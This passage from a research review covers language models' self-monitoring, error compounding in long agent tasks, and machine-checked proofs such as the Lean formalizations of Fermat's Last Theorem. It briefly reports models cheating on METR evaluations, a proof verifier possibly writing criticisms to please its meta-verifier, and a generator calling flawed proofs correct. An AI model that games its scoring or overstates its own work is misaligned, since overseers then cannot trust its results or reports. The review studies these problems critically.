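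On trivia questions, the gap almost vanished. Accuracy rose from 6.5% in the smallest Qwen-2 model to 41.5% in the largest, but filtering always added less than one point. This does not necessarily contradict Kadavath and colleagues' results on trivia, because the gap compares different answers to the same question, while P(IK) compares questions. A model may be able to predict that it will do badly on questions about medieval bishops, and so abstain, but still be unable to correct itself because it cannot tell which of its five guesses about a bishop is right.

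On small sudoku puzzles, by contrast, the ability to check answers appeared only at larger scale. Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters gained nothing from filtering, even though checking a sudoku should be easier than solving it. The 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering added 17 points.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts. The models soon could no longer produce the invented facts they had learned earlier, but they could still recognise many of them. Larger models had an advantage here too, recognising more of these facts than smaller ones.

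### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

*Metacognition* is psychologists' term for monitoring and regulating one's own thinking. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, borrowed methods from research on human metacognition to test 20 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team. The battery has 524 questions in six tasks:

- learning rules about invented words
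- judging claims and stating confidence in the judgement
- working out what other people mean or believe
- using the relevant part of a passage
- comparing quantities, such as 0.000999 and 0.00100
- deciding whether to answer, ask for a hint or decline

After each answer in the first five tasks, the model must keep or withdraw the answer, and then bet or not bet that it is right. The main score is the *withdraw delta*:

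withdraw delta = share of wrong answers withdrawn − share of right answers withdrawn

The score is the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones scores 40 points, however many questions it gets right. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws all of them scores zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, at 39.4 points. Four Gemini models and the reasoning version of Qwen 80B kept nearly every answer. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, even on four tasks where it got everything right. A score near zero may therefore reflect a fixed habit of keeping or withdrawing answers rather than the lack of an internal signal.

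The correlation between accuracy and the average withdraw delta was 0.16, which suggests little relationship in either direction, so Cacioli's description of the accuracy and monitoring rankings as largely inverted is too strong. Very accurate models also have few errors to detect. Sonnet's average includes a delta of 93 points on the task of comparing quantities, where it made only two errors on 88 questions. Without that task, its average would be 26.

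Cacioli used the second task, which was designed to measure monitoring, to test the effect of model size. The table shows withdraw deltas in points, from the smallest model to the largest.

| Family | Models | Second task | Average of the first five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 80B Instruct, 235B, Coder 480B | 30.1, 21.8, 11.2 | 29.5, 23.1, 31.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | nano, mini, full | 17.1, 22.4, 27.7 | 5.1, 23.0, 27.9 |
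| Gemma | 1B, 12B, 27B | 18.3, 18.3, 16.7 | not given, 21.0, 10.9 |

On the second task, monitoring got worse with size in Qwen, improved in GPT-5.4 and stayed about the same in Gemma. Cacioli concludes that there is no universal scaling law for monitoring. The results are no evidence for such a law, but the three trends are uncertain. The task has only 90 questions, which each model answered once. If a model got 20 wrong and withdrew six of those, its detection rate would be 30%, with a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is as large as Qwen's whole decline. The decline also disappears in the average of five tasks, and the largest Qwen model is specialized for programming.

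Cacioli's follow-up, *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), casts doubt on the Gemma trend too. Across all the tasks, Gemma 1B withdrew right answers slightly more often than wrong ones, so Cacioli classed its responses as too uninformative to interpret. Only GPT-5.4 improves on both measures, but OpenAI has not published the sizes of its three versions.

### Judging past answers and regulating future ones

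The sixth task tests whether a model adjusts its approach before answering. A right answer earns full credit, a right answer after a hint earns half, and declining to answer earns a quarter. Across the 20 models, the correlation between the withdraw delta and the share of questions answered directly was *r* = 0.17 (95% interval −0.29 to 0.57). Cacioli suggests that judging past answers and regulating future ones are separate abilities.

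A correlation near zero across 20 models can't show that self-monitoring is unrelated to model size. The confidence interval includes a fairly strong positive relationship, a weak negative one and none at all. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it 38% of the time. Narrowing the interval to about 0.1 either way would take nearly 400 models, more than anyone is likely to test. Models from the same developer also resemble one another, so 20 models provide less information than 20 unrelated ones would.

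Cacioli acknowledges the small sample and relies more on individual cases. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were good at withdrawing wrong answers but answered 98.6% of the questions in the sixth task directly. Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at withdrawing wrong answers and also asked for hints.

But a hint can earn at most half credit, so a model should answer directly whenever it is more than 50% sure. Sonnet earned 91% of the available credit by almost always answering directly, while Haiku earned 80%. Sonnet may have regulated itself well and found few questions hard enough to need a hint. The share of direct answers measures willingness to answer, as a hallucination rate partly does. A better measure would be whether a model asks for hints on the questions it would otherwise get wrong.

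### Predicting success before starting

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested foresight more directly. They gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success before each one. They turned reasoning off because a model might otherwise solve the task before making its prediction.

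Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this. The Claude family was an exception. Its more capable models were less overconfident and had a higher AUROC, which measures how well a model's confidence separates the tasks it solves from those it fails, but most Claude models still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

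Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. The models had a 50% chance of being able to do each task, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of the contracts and made money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost no money. Sonnet's AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious but no better at telling which tasks it could do.

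More recent models also have difficulty predicting their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models inspect 100 substantial programming tasks and predict whether they would succeed. The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini predicted a 99% chance of success on average but succeeded 22% of the time. With only 100 tasks, the intervals are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for Claude). The tasks are also much harder than Barkan and colleagues' tasks, so comparing the two studies can't show whether prediction has improved since the earlier models.

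A model can also predict success fairly well by recognising which tasks are hard. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. The larger model succeeded 36.9% of the time and the smaller one 20.1%. Early in an attempt, both models distinguished tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.830. But among different attempts at the *same* task, the AUROCs fell to 0.606 for the smaller model and 0.456 for the larger one, which is no better than chance. The models could recognise a hard task but could barely tell whether a particular attempt was going wrong, much like the small models whose confidence barely changed at their first wrong step in mathematics.

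In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked models to predict features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a request. The models generally did poorly, and larger or more capable ones were not consistently better.

### The comparison with people

People are overconfident too. The review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that people and language models can be about equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and that both can improve with training.

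People and language models may differ in how they monitor themselves. Psychologists usually think that human confidence depends on a second evaluation of the thoughts behind a decision. Steyvers and Peters suggest that language models may not make such an evaluation unless prompted. This fits the distinct-capabilities view, but similar behaviour in people and models is weak evidence about what happens inside either.

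The review also says larger models tend to have better calibration and discrimination, citing Kadavath et al. and a 2024 study. The newer results make that generalisation harder to defend.

Human metacognition seems to be partly general and partly specific to a subject. In models, training has produced mostly the specific kind. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to state its confidence more accurately. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.72 after training on questions from the same set, but only to 0.59 after training on word problems or trivia.

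### Separating size from post-training

In most of these comparisons, models of different sizes also differ in post-training, which confounds the effect of size. Developers change their methods between generations and may treat the small and large models of a single generation differently. If a large model judges its own output more accurately than a small one does, the reason could be its size or its post-training.

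Post-training can make a large difference to self-monitoring in models of the same size. In Cacioli's battery, the ordinary version of Qwen 80B had an average withdraw delta of 29.5 points and the reasoning version had 1.5, a larger difference than any between the three sizes of Qwen. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that self-checking improved from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters in Qwen models, but that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was not as reliable. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), reinforcement learning made Qwen3-4B more accurate but left its AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.809 compared with 0.806.

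*Mind the Gap* avoided the confound by testing only base models, so its results are the best evidence here that scale itself can improve self-checking. But people mostly use post-trained models, and the benefit may not survive post-training. Scale and post-training can also interact. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) tested for a difference in how models respond to their own text and to other text. Among post-trained models, this difference grew with size. In OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, it was essentially absent before post-training.

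To separate the two, a developer could train base models of four sizes on the same data, then make three versions of each: one with no post-training, one rewarded only for right answers, and one rewarded for both right answers and accurate confidence. Training each version twice would show how much the results vary by chance. That makes 24 models, eight of which are base models that need no further training.

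Every model should then judge the same set of answers, to show whether larger models are better judges. Each model should also judge its own answers, to show whether its judgement keeps up as errors become subtler with scale. The researchers should measure AUROC both across questions and among several answers to the same question, because a model could score well across questions just by recognising which ones are hard. They would also need enough questions for even the most accurate model to make a few hundred errors.

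If AUROC on the models' own answers rose with size in all three versions, scaling would be improving self-monitoring regardless of post-training. If it rose only in the version rewarded for accurate confidence, scale would help only when developers also trained for self-monitoring. If the larger models did better on the shared answers but not on their own, they would have become better at judging answers, but their own errors would have become harder to catch at about the same rate.

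## Long tasks: how small error rates add up

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and one wrong step near the start can spoil everything after it. An error rate that hardly matters in a single answer can therefore determine whether a long task succeeds.

### From error rate to task length

Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that any error ruins the task. It gets two steps right with probability *p* × *p*, and *H* steps right with probability *p*^*H*. To find the length of task it finishes with probability *s*, set *p*^*H* equal to *s* and take logarithms:

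*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

At *p* = 0.99, the agent has an even chance (*s* = 0.5) of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and at *p* = 0.999 that length rises to about 693 steps. This tenfold increase comes from a gain of only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can make progress seem to be slowing when it isn't.

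If a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent repairs every error caught, then at *p* = 0.99 the error rate per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The effective *p* is then 0.999, and the agent can manage 693 steps. This has the same effect as making a tenth as many errors without the check. The two improvements multiply, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and has the check can manage about 6,930 steps.

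Whether the check matters less as models improve depends on whether people give the better models longer tasks. On a 69-step task, the check raises the success rate from 50% to 93% when *p* is 0.99, but only from 93% to 99% when *p* is 0.999. That supports the scaling view. But if people give the better model tasks ten times as long, the check again raises the success rate from 50% to 93%.

### False alarms and errors that nobody can undo

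The example assumed that the check never raises a false alarm. Suppose it also flags 5% of correct steps, and the agent spoils a tenth of those by "repairing" them. This adds about 0.005 errors per step, five times as many as the check misses, and *H* drops from 693 to 116. If the agent spoils more than about 18% of the correct steps that the check flags, it would do better without the check. This danger is realistic, since in Theron's experiments a false warning under one prompt cut Llama's success rate from 76% to 53%.

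The example also assumed that the agent can repair every error it catches. If it can repair only half of them, *H* is 126. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an early error can spread through both the agent's working record and the files or programs it is changing, so later actions may not reverse the damage. The paper's system saves matching checkpoints of both, so the agent can go back and try again with what it learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. Both papers report better results on long tasks, but restoring a checkpoint can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

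Agents repair some errors without such help. *When to Intervene?* gives the recovery rate in computer tasks for each model. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a much lower rate for the small model Qwen3-8B in conversations that involve using software tools. The last column of the table below shows how much each rate would help an agent with *p* = 0.99.

| Model | Errors recovered from | Steps at even odds |
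|---|---|---|
| No recovery | 0% | 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 45.6% | 127 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.9% | 177 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.9% | 203 |
| The check in the example | 90% | 693 |

A model that recovers from two thirds of its errors can complete tasks only three times as long. Most of the benefit comes at high recovery rates, where going from 90% to 99% would multiply the length by another factor of ten.

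The formula is too pessimistic in assuming that every error is fatal. According to *When to Intervene?*, agents completed 20.6% of tasks when they recovered from none of their errors, 18.0% when they recovered from some, and 60.0% when they recovered from all. Recovering from only some errors brought no visible benefit, as one would expect if a single remaining error is often enough to make a task fail. The 60.0% figure may be partly due to easy tasks, on which agents would both recover and succeed more often.

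Half of the recoveries in computer tasks took two steps or fewer, though one took 78. In 172 of the study's 725 recoveries, the people reviewing the record could not identify when the agent noticed its error. For instance, an agent might flip back and forth between two product pages and then pick the right product.

### Execution without planning

Models might fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

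The tests covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, its accuracy averaged less than about 95.5% per turn, so the models must have become less accurate as they went on.

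Larger models lasted many more turns, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size, although no family had more than four sizes to compare. A test of the first turn alone would have missed most of this improvement.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The growing length of the text and the model's own mistakes in it were both likely reasons for the decline. To separate their effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so a planted error did not automatically count against the model in later turns.

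When the history contained no errors, larger models did better at turn 100, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the history contained, the more new ones all the models made, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text tends to continue a history full of errors with more errors.

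Thinking before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

This result partly supports both views. Larger models worked for longer before failing and were less impaired by long texts, with no separate checking. But, as the distinct-capabilities view would predict, scaling did not stop one mistake from leading to others. Preventing this required a different kind of training and more inference-time compute.

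However, the thinking models probably didn't succeed by detecting the planted errors, because their reasoning never referred back to their earlier answers. Sinha and colleagues also found that deleting older turns from the text reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think first. Ignoring earlier turns works when only a running total matters, but an agent halfway through writing a program can't ignore the code it has already written.

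Asking models to check their earlier totals did not solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up the context window, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than without them. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking.

Thinking did let models get much further in a single turn. Of two leading models in 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Under the formula, GPT-5 left about one uncorrected error in every 9,750 steps and Claude one in every 1,900. The task is artificial, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic work by reading descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something similar had happened in 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, but such judgements are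 subjective.

### The same steps in a longer task

Even in models that think first, *p* can depend on the length of the task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 small calculations. Each long chain began with the same 24 steps as a short one, and Qwen got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains but 573 of 800 at the long ones. The success rate of gpt-oss-20b on the shared steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in chains of 96 steps than in chains of 48.

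The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on Qwen and about half of the effect on gpt-oss. Using a *p* measured on short tasks in the formula would therefore make long tasks look easier than they are.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested mostly small or old models and found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third. A curve with constant accuracy per step (*p*) still fitted the overall success rates better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 cases. Mittal's projections for real benchmarks are unreliable, though. An agent with the assumed 61% accuracy per step would complete eight steps about 2% of the time, not the projected 42%.

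### How long a task can agents finish in 2026?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

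*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

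The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, the same increase as adding the 90% check in the example. Agents that write software can run it, read the error messages and try again, so a model that errs often but recovers could have the same horizon as one that rarely errs. We therefore can't tell from the horizon how much of the increase comes from making fewer errors and how much from catching more of them, so this rapid progress doesn't settle which view is right.

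A 50% chance of success is also too low for most work. METR publishes 80% horizons too, but not 99% ones, which would take many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), suggested a simple way to estimate them. If each minute of human working time carries the same risk of failure, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

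Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on, which might mean that agents get better at avoiding or fixing errors as they work. But Zhao shows that the data can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose an agent's chance of success falls by 10% with each extra hour on half of the tasks and by 50% on the other half. It then succeeds at 70% of one-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, a 70% success rate at one hour would fall to 24% at four hours. The risk therefore seems to decline in the mixture, even though it is constant within every task.

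Agents do worse on tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR's November update, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong found that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from the organisation. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tested, but sometimes misread subtle instructions. On an open-ended research task, Mythos also chose poor measures of success to focus on, a mistake that produces no error message.

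Even automatic scoring needs checking. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

Whether it helps an agent to retry a failed task depends on how random its failures are. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of about that length, the model always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt after a failure would succeed half the time if every task were a coin toss, but only one time in six if just the mixed third were.

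Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied this difference because they wanted to know whether future AI systems are more likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently or to fail erratically. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the part of the error that is the same each time, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, and *variance* is the part that comes from differences between attempts. For example, if a model's code passes a software test with probability *q*, the average squared error is 1 − *q*, of which (1 − *q*)² is bias and *q*(1 − *q*) is variance. Variance therefore makes up a fraction *q* of the error. Over many tests, this fraction equals the chance that a new attempt will pass a test that the previous attempt failed, so it measures how much retrying can help.

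Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The variance share was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was partly because hard questions lead to longer reasoning, so they also split each question's answers into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half still had a higher variance share, though its accuracy was about the same.

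This doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic mistakes, because a model may reason for longer on attempts that have already gone wrong. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the variance share fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the remaining errors became more consistent as size increased, but on the hardest ones, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a model is worse, since it also rises when a model goes from always failing a test to sometimes passing it.

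### Comparing repeated attempts

These results bear on a popular way to detect errors, which is to run a model several times and look for disagreement. Two models could each answer 20% of questions wrongly, but in different ways. The first has an 80% chance of being right on every question. If it answers everything twice, its second answer will differ from at least 80% of its wrong first answers and from 20% of its right ones. The second model always gives the same wrong answers to the same 20% of questions, and is right on the rest. Its two sets of answers agree perfectly, so comparing them detects none of its errors.

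Majority voting has the same limit. With five attempts, the first model's accuracy rises from 80% to at least 94%, while the second model's stays at 80%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with o4-mini. They collected 320 answers to each of a set of difficult science questions and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to group size, but bias did not fall.

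If the Qwen3 pattern holds for other models, repeated attempts should therefore expose fewer of a larger model's remaining errors on easy questions. That weakens the case for dropping other checks on those questions, because users have the least reason to doubt a strong model's answer to an easy question, and asking again would produce the same wrong answer.

Long tasks in the real world are also hard to repeat. A company can't have an agent pay the same invoice five times to see whether the amounts agree, though it can compare five proposed payments before approving one. Agreement is harder to judge between attempts at a long task than between short answers, because two correct programs may look different.

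Comparing a model's answer with a second model's helps only if the two models make different mistakes. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that as models grow more capable, their errors become more alike. Catching an error that every attempt repeats requires another source of information, such as a test that runs the code or a person who knows what the result should be.

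## Mathematical proofs: stronger models with stricter checking

Mathematics is probably where AI has advanced furthest. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) mentions several important open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Some of the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training. Developers have nevertheless trained models to mark proofs, and have had agents rewrite some very long proofs so that a computer can check every step. This suggests that falling error rates have not made checking less important, since mathematics should be one of the first fields where that would happen.

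### Teaching a model to mark proofs

Developers often train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. But a solution can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and many proofs don't end in a number. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often accepted proofs with obvious flaws.

They began by training a *verifier*. An earlier DeepSeek model attempted problems from a collection of 17,503, mostly from competitions, and mathematicians marked a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The verifier then practised listing the faults in a proof and giving it a mark, and earned a reward of

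1 − |verifier's mark − mathematician's mark|

This reward depends only on the mark, so a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the fault. The mathematicians therefore marked the verifier's criticisms too, and Shao and colleagues trained a second checker, the *meta-verifier*, to do the same. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's marks stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier's marks were used for both the reward and these quality scores, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that the meta-verifier marks highly, whether or not they are better.

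The third model, the *generator*, writes the proofs. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. It could repair a proof once the verifier had pointed the flaws out. They responded by rewarding it for honest self-assessment as well as for good proofs:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's mark) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-mark) × (quality of self-criticism)

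If the self-criticism is always of full quality, a worthless proof receives a reward of 0 when the generator marks it 1 and 0.24 when the generator marks it 0. A perfect proof with a self-mark of 1 receives 1. If the only plausible outcomes are a perfect or a worthless proof, the generator maximizes its expected reward by claiming success only when its confidence is above 50%, the same threshold as in AA-Omniscience. But accuracy here means agreement with the verifier, so the reward does not encourage the generator to report a flaw that the verifier would miss.

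As the generator improved, the flaws in its proofs became harder to find, so Shao and colleagues used more computation to check them. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof, used the meta-verifier to confirm the reported faults, and trained a better verifier on the results. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely. By the end, one model could write proofs and check them.

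### Self-checking in competitions

The trained generator can also revise a proof over several rounds, stopping when it gives itself full marks or reaches a limit. Shao and colleagues tested this on 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Raising the limit from one attempt to eight substantially improved average proof quality. When the generator picked its best proof from 32 separate runs, its choices scored well above the average run, so it could distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones on the same problem. However, the verifier scored these proofs, and it may miss the same errors as the generator.

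The competition results are better evidence because mathematicians marked them. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with a best human score of 90. On the problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified real faults in its own proofs.

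Invented faults are such a problem because a proof must pass all 64 examinations. If each examination has a 5% chance of wrongly faulting a correct proof, and the examinations are independent, the proof will pass all 64 only about 4% of the time. At 1%, it will pass 53% of the time. As with repeated attempts at a question, repeated examinations can't catch a flaw that the model always overlooks.

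### What Lean checks

A *proof assistant* does the final check of a proof without relying on the model's judgement. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a core program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the axioms and results already proved. If a step doesn't follow, the proof fails to compile, however plausible it looks. Lean is the best-known proof assistant in recent AI work.

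Lean detects every invalid step, barring bugs in Lean itself. It also rejects valid arguments that leave out a detail. These rejections could be called false alarms, but an agent can't mistake them for successes. It has to fill in the missing detail and try again.

Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people had in mind. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean lets the numbers be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

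In that case people would notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too weak is harder to notice. If someone accidentally wrote Fermat's theorem only for *n* = 3, Lean would accept a valid proof of it, and the proof could correctly be labelled "checked in Lean" even though it didn't cover the full theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with accompanying Lean code. According to Xena, in about 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw it beside the paper might easily assume so. *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2* (Testa, 2026) warns that AI-written definitions and statements are more prone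 to such mismatches than human-written ones, though people tend to spot them quickly.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

The history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows how hard it is for people to check a long proof. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993. Two months into an intensive review, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles took a year to repair with the help of a former student, Richard Taylor. The published proof is 129 pages long.

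In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the proof is 13 million lines long. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Lean couldn't have detected this, since a project can stall while every proof in it is valid. The team then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that breaks a theorem into smaller statements and records which ones still need proofs.

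Prove2Me lets an agent prove a theorem by assuming the statements it depends on, leaving those for others to prove. If one of them is false, all the work that relies on it may be useless, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how this checking worked and where it failed. On the last morning, an agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one). Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that a reviewer had passed. The reviewer rechecked its argument and found that it had cancelled a term on the wrong side of an equation.

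Claude chose most of these excerpts, and they don't give a detection rate. But they do show that the agents' own checking served to prevent wasted work. An error in review could waste days of work, but it couldn't make the final proof wrong, because Lean would never have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

Prove2Me had compiled each proof separately, so when the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, the team still had to check that the proofs worked together. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source, then built them as a single project. A tool called comparator confirmed that the final theorem was the intended one. Nanoda, an independently written version of Lean's kernel, also accepted every part. Using a second kernel is a sensible precaution because Lean has had a *soundness bug*, a flaw that can let it accept an invalid proof.

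People wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional messages about priorities. Nobody has refereed the 13 million lines as mathematics. This hardly matters for the truth of Fermat's Last Theorem, because the final statement uses only whole numbers and powers, and a strange definition in the middle of the proof can't change what that statement means. It would matter to anyone who wanted to reuse the intermediate results. Claude's versions of several famous theorems cover only the cases this proof needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems.

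*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with a stronger model, in which 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing them. They used a third as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model writes) as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a head start, with 60 statements to aim for and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The stronger model needed less human guidance, but a grader still checked every proof the agents submitted.

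### The classification of finite simple groups

A *group* is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. Its original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote the proof in 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

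The work exposed errors in the published articles. Most were trivial, such as misprints and mistakes in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were noteworthy, about one for every 440 pages. The most substantial concerned a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) states that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) avoided the problem by taking a different route. Axiom consulted expert group theorists about the list of errors.

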